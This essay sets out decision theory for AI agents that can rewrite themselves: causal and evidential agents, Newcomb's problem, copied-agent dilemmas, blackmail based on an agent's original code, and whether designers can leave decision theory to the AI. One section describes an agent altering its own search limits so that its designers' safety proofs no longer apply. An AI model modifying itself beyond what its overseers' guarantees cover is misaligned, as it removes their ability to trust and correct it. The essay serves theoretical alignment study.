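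This matters for programs that learn by trial and error. Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent has that policy. Buying an umbrella every day is not ratifiable, because the price under that policy is 3 and the commuter would do better not to buy after a dry forecast. Buying only after a rain forecast is ratifiable, so a learner that kept trying both options could settle on that policy and pay 3.6 a day on average, but it could never settle on buying every day, which costs 3.

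In Newcomb's problem, there is only one observation, so the sum has a single term and updating can't make the agent choose badly. A CDT agent may still want to rewrite itself, because it holds the prediction fixed when it evaluates an action, so its estimate differs from the expected utility conditional on taking that action. When the sum separates, updating gives the agent no reason to rewrite itself, but CDT still can if someone predicts the action.

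Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. With most of what a car encounters, such as a bend in the road or a patch of ice, the outcome depends on what the car does and not on its policy. An agent in such a world could update on most of what it sees and make exceptions for the Newcomblike parts.

### Updating on some evidence and ignoring the rest

The coin of unknown bias, where Omega lets the agent watch ten practice tosses before the one that counts, shows where the exceptions are. Demski and colleagues divide the expected utility of a choice into branches, one for each observation, as in the umbrella sum. They argue that an updateless agent will act in a branch as if it had updated if its choice there has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on how likely each branch is.

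When Omega's forecast takes account of the practice tosses the agent saw, what the agent would do after seven heads has no effect on what it gets after three. Each result of the practice tosses therefore has its own term in the expected-value sum, so the agent can update on them and pay only if *h*, the revised probability of heads, is below 10/11. The final toss lacks this independence, because what the agent would do on heads determines what it receives on tails.

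If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, paying after a particular number of heads also raises the chance of the prize after every other number, so the terms again depend on one another. Paying after any of the eleven possible numbers adds (50 − 10*h*)/11 dollars to the policy's value. This is positive even if *h* is 1, so no run of practice tosses could make refusal worthwhile.

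### How much a predictor has to change

An environment can depend on the agent's policy without giving an updating agent any reason to rewrite itself. If the umbrella seller charged occasional customers 4.20 instead of 6, buying only after a rain forecast would be worth −2.88, which is still better than buying every day at 3. The commuter gains from a rewrite only if occasional customers pay more than 4.50.

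His beliefs about the seller matter as well. Suppose he isn't sure whether she sets her price by his policy (3 or 6) or charges everyone 4, and he can't find out before he chooses. Then buying every day is the better policy only if he thinks it more than two-thirds likely that she is a predictor. If he could tell the two kinds of seller apart, he could buy every day from the predictor and follow the forecast with the fixed-price seller. Even a small chance of meeting the predictor would then justify a free rewrite.

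The rewrite would also be narrow. He would change only what he does after a dry forecast at the predictor's stall, and he could go on updating on train times, the price of coffee and anything else where the outcome depends only on what he does. An agent that updates and picks the action with the highest conditional expected utility is already stable wherever that action matches the policy that is best by its beliefs at the time of the rewrite. It has to depart from updating only where that policy prescribes something different.

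## Newcomb's problem and the copied agent

A CDT agent can want to rewrite itself even when it has nothing to update on, because when it chooses, it treats any prediction of its choice as already fixed. In Newcomb's problem, box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, Omega, predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. In the original version, Omega also leaves box B empty if it predicts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. One-boxing means taking only box B, and two-boxing means taking both.

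If the agent thinks the million is there with probability *p*, CDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the agent two-boxes whatever *p* is. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes an agent that knows two-thirds of people one-box and uses that fraction as *p*. It expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes but gets $1,000. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the estimate is wrong because the calculation cuts the act off from the agent's source code, which Omega examined.

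Defenders of two-boxing know that it leaves them poorer. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines a two-boxer called Rachel. She admits she would have been better off as the kind of person who leaves the $1,000 behind. But she says that wishing to be such a person is wishing for the options they get, and that taking the money was right given the options she had. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By committing, he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. The two camps therefore agree that an agent should rewrite itself to one-box before the prediction if it can, but disagree about what it should do if it still has a decision to make.

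### A rewrite at seven o'clock

Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7:00 and will play Omega's game at 9:00. If Omega scans it at 8:00, Omega will read the new code, so becoming a one-boxer causes the million to be in the box. A one-boxing successor is worth $1,000,000 and a two-boxing one $1,000, so the agent would pay up to $999,000 for the rewrite. Even if Omega sometimes errs, the one-boxer is worth more as long as Omega's probability *q* of being right about either kind of successor is above 50.05%.

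An agent that can't edit its code might pay to get the same result another way. In Arbital's example, it pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left box B empty, because getting rid of the assistant is by then worth $1,000 to it. Rewriting its code prevents this reversal, because the successor doesn't want to undo the change.

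Now suppose Omega scanned the agent at 6:00. At 7:00, the agent believes that changing its code can't affect the scan, so it assigns a fixed probability *p* to the million being there. The table compares three successors on both assumptions. The last column shows what each would actually receive if Omega is infallible and foresees the rewrite.

| Successor | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00, as the CDT agent reckons | Scan at 6:00, what it receives |
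|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | 1,000,000*p* | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxes unless the scan came before 7:00 | $1,000,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent expects the third successor to do as well as the first after a late scan and $1,000 better after an early one. If it gives an early scan probability *e*, adding the exception raises its expected payoff by 1,000*e* dollars. That gain is positive whenever *e* is above zero, and the agent loses nothing by rewriting itself, so it has a strict motive to write the exception. It would have the same motive even if it worked out that Omega must have foreseen the exception and left the box empty. With *p* at zero, it would expect the third successor to leave with $1,000 and the first to leave with nothing.

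### The dispute about the exception

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) states without proof that CDT, if it can modify itself, turns into "a crippled and inelegant form" of his own theory. A reader objected in the post's discussion that the agent has no reason to write in any exception. The reader argued that at seven o'clock the agent is choosing between algorithms, not between one box and two, and that Omega, looking at the code at 6:59, already knows the agent will rewrite itself a minute later and one-box from then on.

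The reply was that the agent ignores what Omega knew at 6:59 because its decision at seven does not affect that knowledge. The agent calculates only that the exception will bring in an extra thousand dollars. If it also reasoned that Omega had foreseen the rewrite, and chose its code accordingly, it would already be a timeless agent and would not have needed a rewrite to one-box. The objection also assumes what Omega will foresee. An infallible Omega foresees whatever code the agent ends up writing, including any exception.

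The objector later suggested that he and his opponent had made different assumptions about self-modification, which standard CDT doesn't cover. He had assumed that the old algorithm picks a new one without controlling its individual decisions, while his opponent let the old algorithm specify what its successor would do in each case.

This does explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the agent can only stay as it is at 7:00 or become an unconditional one-boxer. According to CDT, becoming a one-boxer gains $999,000 if the scan comes later and loses $1,000 if it came earlier. The agent therefore makes the change unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the scan came first. It would do the same if it could write any code but its successor would never learn the time of the scan, because the successor couldn't apply the exception for earlier scans. But the argument for updatelessness assumes that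 the agent can create a successor with any policy. If it can, and the successor will know the time of the scan, the CDT agent includes the exception.

A participant in the discussion also remarked that every timeless agent must have developed from something that wasn't one, and compared a former CDT program that changed itself to an adult who follows timeless decision theory but didn't understand it as a child. The comparison suits an agent that has changed its mind about how to choose. An adult who has come to think one-boxing is right will one-box even if Omega studied her when she was six. The CDT agent at 7:00 hasn't changed its mind about anything. It adopts one-boxing because CDT recommends doing so, and only in the cases where CDT recommends it.

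### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which nobody makes a forecast. The agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects, without communicating, and the agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The copy's payoffs mirror these. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, and the agent holds *p* fixed, the agent's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

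In the example, the agent can rewrite itself at *t* = 1, someone copies it at *t* = 2, both agents can rewrite themselves at *t* = 3, and they play at *t* = 4. At *t* = 1, the agent can see that whatever it turns itself into will be copied. If it becomes a cooperator, it causes its copy to be a cooperator too and gets 2. If it stays as it is, it gets 1, so it rewrites itself to be a cooperator.

Suppose it fails to do this at *t* = 1 and gets its next chance at *t* = 3. The copy now exists, and changing one of them does not cause the other to change. Becoming a cooperator is therefore worth 2*p* and staying a defector 2*p* + 1, the same comparison that made it defect in the first place. It declines the rewrite, and so does its copy, which has the same code and information. They get 1 each when they could have had 2. A CDT agent at this stage would even give up as much as 1 unit of payoff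 to avoid becoming a cooperator.

The same calculation would be correct for a programmer who could alter one of the two agents after the copying and leave the other alone. Soares and Fallenstein agree that she should make it defect. The other agent's choice would stay the same, and hers would get 1 more than it would by cooperating. At *t* = 3, the agent reasons as though it were this programmer, although its copy has the same opportunity and is about to use it in the same way.

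The example assumes that the two players are identical and deterministic, and this matters at *t* = 1 as well. If each player could tell whether it was the original, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, its best policy at *t* = 1 would be to defect as the original and cooperate as the copy, which would give the original 3. The case for cooperating depends on the two players' actions being linked, but they don't have to match perfectly. Suppose the copy does the same as the agent with probability *s*, whether the agent cooperates or defects. A cooperator then expects 2*s* and a defector *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better when *s* is above 75%. With the 90% match that Soares and Fallenstein mention, a cooperator expects 1.8 and a defector 1.2.

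### Why the answer changes between the two rewrites

The farmer who saw a low barometer abandoned the best policy because he had learned something. The copied agent learns nothing important between *t* = 1 and *t* = 3. It knew from the start that someone would copy it and that it would then play the copy, and both happened as expected. Its preferences haven't changed either.

Soares and Fallenstein think the change lies in what the agent is maximizing. An instruction to maximize expected utility is incomplete without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. They call the preferences and this method together an *optimization target*. CDT treats the copy's behaviour as an effect of the agent's choice at *t* = 1, but holds it fixed at *t* = 3. The agent at *t* = 1 can foresee this shift and has a reason to prevent it, just as it would if it foresaw a change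 in its values.

When Soares and Fallenstein advise a CDT agent to hold its successor to the standard of time *t*, they therefore mean that the successor should always do what would have been best according to causal counterfactuals drawn at *t*. In symbols, the agent ranks policies by

V*ₜ*(π) = Σ P*ₜ*(*w* ‖ π) · u(*w*),

where the sum runs over the ways *w* the world might be, and P*ₜ*(*w* ‖ π) is the probability that the agent at time *t* gives to *w* on the supposition that it sets its successor's policy to π and everything the rewrite doesn't affect stays the same. In Newcomb's problem with a rewrite at 7:00, changing π changes the probability of the million if the scan comes at 8:00. It leaves the probability alone if the scan came at 6:00. The exception doesn't have to be a separate instruction, since any successor that follows the best policy by V₇ will behave as if it contained one.

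For a CDT agent, the moment of the rewrite therefore fixes not only the successor's probabilities but also which facts the successor will treat as beyond its influence. The two can come apart in Omega's coin toss, where the agent pays $10 on heads to be the kind of agent that gets $100 on tails. Suppose Omega has already scanned the agent but has not yet tossed the coin. The agent knows nothing about how the coin will land, so its probabilities are the same as they were before the scan. But a CDT agent now regards the forecast as settled. A policy of paying would cost it $5 on average and cause no gain, so it makes itself a refuser. (An evidential agent may draw the line elsewhere, because it can treat its choice as evidence about a forecast that it doesn't affect.)

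Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such a successor would do better than an agent that kept following CDT, since it would do well in every Newcomblike problem that began after *t*. It would still do badly in those that began earlier. They don't think a CDT agent can be left to repair its own decision theory, because it improves its ability to pursue the target it had when it rewrote itself, and it will resist some changes that would make it better off.

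### "Logical after seven, causal before"

Logical decision theories, which include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, tell an agent to choose as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. According to Arbital, logical decision theorists "in general" think son-of-CDT's algorithm can be summarized as following logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7:00 and CDT for correlations formed before then.

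The shorthand gives the right answers in both cases so far. In Newcomb's problem, the successor one-boxes after a late scan and two-boxes after an early one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with a clone made after 7:00 and defects against one made before. It defects against the earlier clone even though that clone also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7:00 and turns itself into exactly the same program.

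Suppose someone cloned the agent at 6:00, both rewrote themselves at 7:00, and someone cloned the agent again at 8:00. There are now three copies of one program. The agent and the younger clone cooperate with each other, but both defect against the older clone, which defects against them. The older clone has the same code as the others and differs only in its ancestry, because it split off before the agent rewrote itself.

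According to Arbital, any successors that son-of-CDT builds will all inherit its 7:00 cut-off. Son-of-CDT ranks policies by V₇, and by that standard moving the cut-off could only lose money. A successor built at noon that moved the cut-off to noon would two-box whenever Omega had scanned its predecessor between 7:00 and noon, and the 7:00 agent could still influence those predictions. The cut-off is 7:00 only because that is when the original agent got access to its own code.

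The cut-off shows how a causal agent could imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems, as Yudkowsky claimed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), but not on all of them. If an agent rewrites itself early in its life, most of the predictions it will ever face may still lie ahead. But many of the correlations will already exist if it can rewrite itself only after its developers have distributed thousands of copies of its code.

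### Doubts about the shorthand

One reader of Arbital's formula thought a CDT agent would go further and build a successor that always followed logical decision theory. He imagined a CDT agent that wants only paperclips and has to choose between keeping control, handing over to a successor with the 7:00 cut-off, and handing over to one without it. He argued that the successor without the cut-off would do best in Newcomb's problem no matter when the scan happened, so it would collect the most resources and make the most paperclips. Since the CDT agent doesn't care how its successor thinks, he saw no reason for it to choose anything else.

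He was told that "would make the most paperclips" has to mean what it means in CDT. The agent compares successors while holding past predictions fixed, and on that comparison the fully logical successor gives up $1,000 whenever the prediction was based on an early scan. If a CDT agent would build a logical agent without an exception, it would also one-box when it faced the boxes itself, since CDT gives no special weight to acts inside the agent's own head. The reader then explained that he had assumed building a successor would make Omega revise its prediction. That assumption turns the early scan into a late one, so the agent can cause the million to be there and builds a one-boxer for ordinary causal reasons.

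Another difficulty is which logical decision theory the successor is supposed to follow. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which you submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma among AIs that Omega has created. These AIs use timeless decision theory, can't modify themselves, and can see your program's source code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. If you submit a CDT program, each of Omega's AIs thinks it is equally likely to face your program or another AI like itself. Its expected payoff is then 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless program, everyone would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

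The other AIs see the code only after you have written it, so its influence on them is causal. The commenter pointed out that CDT and timeless decision theory agree on what to submit, which is a defector. The shorthand "logical decision theory for later correlations" gives the wrong answer in this game if it means that the successor thinks like a timeless agent about everyone who reads its code after 7:00. Soares and Fallenstein's rule gives the right answer because the agent compares the effects of each possible successor, and the rule doesn't restrict how that successor thinks. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was meant for problems where the other party's behaviour depends directly on yours. He also wondered whether Omega's AIs might do better to defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, which would remove the reason for submitting one, and he considered it an open question who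 moves first in such a contest.

The shorthand also assumes that payoffs depend only on what the successor does. If someone gave agents large rewards for using the rule "choose the first option in alphabetical order", a CDT agent might modify itself to use that rule.

### Causes and clock times

To a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7:00, an event matters only if it depends causally on the rewrite. Nothing that happened before 7:00 does, and some later events don't either, so a correlation doesn't count just because it formed after 7:00.

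Suppose Omega keeps a pair of boxes on Mars and fills them at 7:02, using a copy of the agent's code that it received the day before. Even at its closest, Mars is about three light-minutes away, so no signal from the agent's 7:00 rewrite can arrive in time. The rewrite can't affect what goes into the boxes, even though Omega fills them afterward, so the successor takes both. The rewrite also can't affect a stranger's program on a distant planet that happens to reason exactly as the successor does. The two programs might act alike for as long as they run, but neither causes the other's actions, so son-of-CDT will defect if they play a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating.

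Distance isn't necessary. In an online discussion of the question, one participant imagined two predictors that each copied the agent's code just before it rewrote itself, and that can work out from the copy exactly what it will do. The first waits to observe the rewritten agent and responds to what it sees, while the second responds to its own calculation from the old copy. Even if they reach the same conclusions and act on them at the same time, the agent will treat them differently, because only the first is responding to something the rewrite caused. The participant offered this as a guess about what CDT implies, and the person he was talking to accepted the example but added that nobody yet understood the matter in technical detail. The conclusion does follow from V*ₜ*, provided that the agent models the second predictor's calculation as independent of its own choice.

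Suppose Omega takes a snapshot of the agent at 6:00, uses it to make its prediction at 8:30, and runs the game at 9:00. Omega makes the prediction after the rewrite, but the prediction depends only on the snapshot, so under CDT the successor should take both boxes. Now suppose there is some chance *c* that Omega checks the agent's current code before it fills box B and corrects its prediction if necessary. One-boxing then adds $1,000,000*c* to the expected contents of the box, at a cost of $1,000, so the successor should one-box if *c* is above one in a thousand.

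If there is no such chance, the exception applies to the snapshot indefinitely. Even if the successor met Omega after running for twenty years, it would still take both boxes on learning that the prediction came from the 6:00 snapshot. It would also act as if it could not influence anyone else who held a copy of the original code, including people who had kept the code to blackmail it.

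## Blackmail and bargaining based on the agent's original code

A CDT agent that two-boxes after an early scan thinks it gains $1,000. The same reasoning exposes it to blackmail by anyone who kept an old copy of its code. Soares and Fallenstein show this by comparing two cases.

In the blackmail case, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher steals its source code, which lets her predict exactly what it will do. She has also written a virus that would crash the market a day after its release, costing her and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI sends her $100 million before then. Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But the researcher would also lose $150 million if the agent refused, so even if she were risk-neutral, she would release the virus only if she thought the agent was more than 60%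 likely to pay. She is in fact risk-averse, so she wants to be more confident than that, and she would not blackmail an agent she expected to refuse. A CDT agent that knows someone is about to steal its code will therefore rewrite itself to refuse, and would pay for the chance to do so.

### Retro Blackmail

In the second case, *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher has the agent's original code. The agent knows the situation and can rewrite itself after she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. She allows for this in her forecast. The *patch* is the rewrite that would make the agent refuse her demand.

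The researcher can work out from the agent's original code what the agent will turn itself into, so she doesn't need to see the new code. She could run a model of the agent up to the moment of the threat, or check which decision theory it uses. She releases the virus only if the model doesn't apply the patch, because she expects a patched agent to refuse. The table gives the agent's losses in millions of dollars.

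| | Model applies the patch, so no virus | Model declines the patch, so virus released |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent applies the patch** | 0 | 150 |
| **Agent declines the patch** | 0 | 100 |

The model runs on the researcher's computer from a file that the CDT agent can no longer change, so the agent treats the model's choice as fixed, even if it doesn't know what that choice is. If the model applies the patch, there will be no virus, and it doesn't matter what the agent does. If the model declines the patch, the virus will come, and a patched agent will lose 150 instead of the 100 an unpatched one would lose. Since the patch can't help and might hurt, the agent declines it.

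If the agent gives probability *r* to the model declining the patch, it expects to lose 150*r* million dollars with the patch and 100*r* million without it, so it calculates that the patch would cost it 50*r* million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that *r* can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal diagram. The agent may reason that CDT agents decline the patch and that the researcher is modelling a CDT agent. It would then give up $49 million to stop anyone from patching it. Including the $100 million for the researcher, it would lose $149 million and think it had saved $1 million. If it were certain that the model would apply the patch, it would be indifferent and might apply the patch too, but the slightest doubt would make it decline.

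Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that lets the agent reason differently. The model started from the same code as the agent and is considering the same patch for the same reasons, so it will reach the same conclusion. The agent can then ignore the two cells of the table where their choices differ. If both apply the patch, the agent loses nothing, and if both decline, it loses $100 million. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the model makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s*, the agent expects to lose $150(1 − *s*) million with the patch and $100*s* million without it, so it should apply the patch whenever *s* is above 60%.

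CDT's calculation would be correct if the change came from outside. Suppose the agent's developers patched it after the theft, and the researcher could find no hint in the original code that they would. She would expect payment and release the virus, and the agent would refuse and lose $150 million. The programmer who altered one of two copies after the copying was in the same position as these developers. But when the agent itself decides whether to apply the patch, its decision follows from code that the researcher has already analysed.

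One reader thought the case was a kind of cheating, because the researcher seems to go back in time and force an earlier version of the agent not to change itself. The reply was that the agent is free to apply the patch, and the researcher would never threaten it if its original code would lead it to do so. The agent declines because, according to CDT, it is too late to influence the forecast.

### A rewrite before the theft

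Applying the patch sooner works if the researcher steals whatever code the agent is running at the time, but not if she steals the original. Suppose the developers start the agent on Monday and keep a backup of its code. The agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday, the researcher copies the backup on Wednesday, and she decides about the virus on Thursday. Tuesday's rewrite would come before the theft but wouldn't change the backup. The agent therefore compares 150*r* with 100*r* on Tuesday, just as it would on Thursday morning, and declines the patch.

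Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that started out with CDT would never remove this weakness. The original code already exists when the agent first runs, so nothing the agent does, even at that moment, can affect a forecast based on that code. For the causal cut-off, the researcher's scan counts as having taken place on Monday.

The agent could still protect itself by causal means. If it could erase the backup on Tuesday and was sure that the blackmail would otherwise follow, it would pay up to $100 million to erase it. It might also apply the patch if it thought the researcher would look at its current code. Suppose she checks with probability *c* before releasing the virus, and gives up if she finds the patch. With *r* at 1, a patched agent expects to lose $150(1 − *c*) million and an unpatched one $100 million, so the patch is worthwhile if *c* is above 1/3. Neither method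 helps against someone who looks only at a copy of the original code that the agent can't erase.

The developers can prevent the blackmail by writing an agent that refuses, because the code they write on Monday determines what is in the backup. They would do this even if they followed CDT themselves. A CDT agent can't do the same for itself, because its original code is already in the backup by the time it can choose anything.

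### Why choosing policies is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein also consider an updateless version of CDT, which judges whole policies by their causal effects. It refuses to pay in the first blackmail case, because a policy of refusing causes a researcher who reads the agent's code to leave the agent alone. It pays in Retro Blackmail, because the agent's choice of policy can't affect a forecast that the researcher makes from the original code. A policy of refusing is therefore worth −150*r* and a policy of paying −100*r*.

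The agent's mistake in Retro Blackmail therefore doesn't come from updating. When it declines the patch, it hasn't seen a virus and may not have received any threat. The rewritten agent can be fully updateless and still pay, because paying was the best policy according to the beliefs it held when it rewrote itself. The argument from reflective stability implies that a CDT agent would commit itself to a policy, but not that the policy would protect it from people who have its original code.

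To make the agent refuse, Soares and Fallenstein add UDT's second idea, that the agent's choice also determines what the researcher's model does. They admit that nobody had yet formalized this idea satisfactorily. One approach adds logical connections to a causal diagram, but it is unclear how to represent these connections or how a change at one point should affect the rest of the diagram.

### Splitting ten dollars

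Yudkowsky gave a bargaining version of the problem in an online exchange in 2018. It uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. A CDT agent makes the proposal to an agent that follows logical decision theory and has predictably settled on refusing anything under $9.99. The CDT agent takes this policy as given and offers $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing.

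If the CDT agent can build a successor to play in its place, it would like to build one that never offers more than $5. This would work if the other side set its demand only after reading the successor's code, and took the best deal it could get from that code. But in Yudkowsky's account, the other side has already worked out how the CDT agent reasons and will refuse anything under $9.99 from whatever the agent builds. A stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds the compliant one, as the other side foresaw. Each later successor has the same reason to build a compliant successor of its own.

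The CDT agent accepts such a lopsided split only if it is almost certain of the other side's demand. Suppose it thinks the other side will hold out for $9.99 with probability *k* and will otherwise accept $5. A successor that offers $9.99 is worth one cent, and a successor that offers $5 is worth 5(1 − *k*) dollars, so the agent builds the first only if *k* is above 99.8%. If the demand were $8, giving in would leave the agent $2, and it would do so at any *k* above 60%, so a bargainer who isn't sure of being believed would do better to ask for less.

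The other participant in the exchange asked whether an agent that can modify itself freely before any rival exists could make itself unexploitable in time. Yudkowsky said no, because the agent would predict that a later rival would ignore the attempt. The causal cut-off alone doesn't imply this, since a rival that appears later can read the successor's code, so the rewrite can affect what the rival does. A rival that faces a stubborn successor must choose between $5 and nothing, and the agent gives up on stubbornness only if it expects the rival to choose nothing. The rival does have a motive to refuse the $5, because its refusals make CDT agents build compliant successors.

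But rivals of other kinds of agents can have this motive too. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, Nuke, that a player can use as a threat. One view is that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock, meaning a player that defects whatever anyone threatens, so a rational agent should prefer being a rock to giving in. Another view is that a player can have a good reason to become someone who nukes rocks, which is to show others that turning themselves into rocks won't save them. If that reason is good enough to support the $9.99 demand, any kind of agent could act on it against any other kind. In another discussion, a reader made this point about threats of war, which an extortionist could make to the descendants of UDT agents as easily as to those of CDT agents.

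Logical agents do have one advantage, because they can treat their own readiness to give in as the cause of the demand and refuse for that reason, even if the other side formed its expectations long ago. A CDT agent can reason this way only about expectations that its rewrite can still affect. This makes the CDT agent the easier target, but it doesn't settle what happens when two stubborn agents meet, or guarantee that the logical agent will get its $9.99.

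Yudkowsky's critic also asked how a rival would recognize son-of-CDT. A CDT agent would build any kind of agent that the rival treated fairly, so to exploit the successor, the rival would have to exploit every agent with a CDT ancestor, perhaps even one whose human designer had reasoned causally. Yudkowsky answered that CDT agents would tend to build one particular algorithm, which is as well defined as CDT itself. The critic replied that the successor could be anything, since it depends on which adversaries the agent expects. The agent's beliefs do determine the successor's policy, but a rival that knows those beliefs can work out the policy too. In the $9.99 case, the rival only needs to do this for the agent it is facing.

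Another participant suggested that the successor could hide its origin. Suppose the rival can't tell strangers apart. A fraction *d* of them are compliant descendants of CDT agents and offer the least they expect the rival to accept, while the rest always offer $5. Holding out for $9.99 earns the rival 9.99*d* dollars on average, and accepting $5 earns it $5 from everyone. Holding out therefore earns more only if at least slightly more than half the strangers are compliant, so a disguise can protect the successor as long as enough other agents are stubborn.

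### Whether to leave the choice of decision theory to the agent

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to answer an objection to their research, that designers could leave decision theory to an intelligent system because it has an incentive to improve the way it makes decisions. They reply that the system would judge any improvement by its present standard, and a CDT agent would prefer a successor that pays the blackmailer to one that refuses. They therefore think designers have to choose the right standard at the start, just as they have to choose the right goals.

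One post called son-of-X agents opaque and hard to reason about. In reply, a researcher with a different approach to AI safety asked why anyone who trusts X to make decisions should stop trusting it when it picks a successor. The researcher argued that anyone who doesn't trust X already has a problem, whatever the successor is like, and saw no more need to study the choice of a successor than any other choice the agent will make.

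The question about trust is fair, because Retro Blackmail doesn't show that choosing a successor adds a new danger. The CDT agent declines the patch for the same reason it would pay the researcher, and its successor is no easier to blackmail than an unmodified CDT agent. But the point about distrust is enough for Soares and Fallenstein's argument. If X makes bad decisions when someone predicts it from old code, it can pass the defect on to its successor, and the designers can't count on the agent to remove it.

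The researcher accepted that a suboptimal decision theory would have some drawbacks, but thought other problems were far more pressing, such as how to keep search and learning safe when data are limited. Failure on those problems seemed more likely to be fatal by default, and progress in decision theory didn't seem to make them easier. The researcher also thought there was a good chance that a better understanding of how to build AI for limited tasks would make the decision-theory problems obsolete. Retro Blackmail doesn't refute this ranking, because it shows that the defect can persist but not how often anyone could exploit it. An exploiter would need the original code, a reliable way to predict the agent's behavior from it, and a threat worth making.

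Designers might trust a CDT agent with some tasks, such as buying umbrellas, but not others, such as dealing with predictors. Yudkowsky allowed that a CDT agent could plausibly carry out a limited task safely if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent across all domains, and couldn't freely modify itself. He thought designers would still need to understand logical decision theory to know which restrictions to impose. His critic thought a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would almost certainly turn out well, since if it was the first of its kind, it could prevent rivals that could exploit it from appearing.

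*Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives a reason to care about the starting decision theory that is unrelated to blackmail. Suppose designers have proved that a program's internal search can't produce a malicious program that takes over the system, but their proof assumes that the search runs for exactly 100 steps. If more steps give better results, the program may raise the limit, and the proof no longer applies. Similarly, if an agent replaces a bad decision theory, any safety argument that relied on the old theory fails. Designers should therefore pay special attention to the choice of a successor because, unlike most of the agent's choices, it may invalidate what they know about the agent, even if the successor gets better outcomes. A stable decision theory would remove one reason for such changes, though the program could still have other reasons to alter its search.

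In a later discussion, one participant compared decision theories to values, because sufficiently intelligent agents may not converge on the same one, and an agent that starts with CDT rewrites itself into something different from one that starts with EDT. Another expected much convergence, but only among agents whose starting points are in the same class, as with probabilities, where no evidence can persuade an agent of something it gave probability zero. Retro Blackmail supports the first view for agents that choose successors by their present theory, since a CDT agent and a logical agent could agree on every fact about the researcher and still disagree about the patch.

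Dai has suggested another way to leave the matter to the AI, which would ideally solve decision theory by doing good philosophy rather than by reasoning through its current decision theory. He worries less that it would settle on CDT or son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake. For example, it might spend too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of delegation in 2012. He doubted that anyone who couldn't solve a philosophical problem could know that a given computation would solve it, and compared the idea to a program that needs a thousand years of computing time to solve the problem of free will.

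Soares and Fallenstein's argument concerns agents that rank successors by the theory they already use, so it doesn't rule out Dai's proposal. An agent that could be persuaded by an argument against CDT might apply the patch. If the researcher could foresee this from the original code, she would not release the virus.

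## An evidential agent before and after it reads the message

An EDT agent can escape Retro Blackmail if it can rewrite itself before the researcher releases the virus. It treats applying the patch as evidence that her model of it did the same and that no virus is coming, so it applies the patch, even though she has had its original code since Monday. But if its first chance comes after the virus is out, it already knows that the model declined the patch. Refusing to pay would now cost it $150 million, while paying would cost $100 million, so it leaves its code unchanged and pays.

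How an evidential agent rewrites itself depends on what it has learned by the time of the rewrite, not on the date of the scan. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable under self-modification for much the same reasons as CDT. They describe a case in which a single message changes what an EDT agent wants to become.

### Evidential Blackmail

An AI that trades stocks has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force the executive to resign and cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher has the AI's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and works out whether the AI would pay her $100 million on reading a message she has drafted. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would not. In the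 message she explains this procedure and asks for the money, without revealing which of the two cases is true.

The table gives the AI's losses in millions of dollars.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on reading the message | Message arrives, loses 100 | No message, loses 150 | 100.2 |
| Refuse on reading the message | No message, loses 0 | Message arrives, loses 150 | 0.6 |

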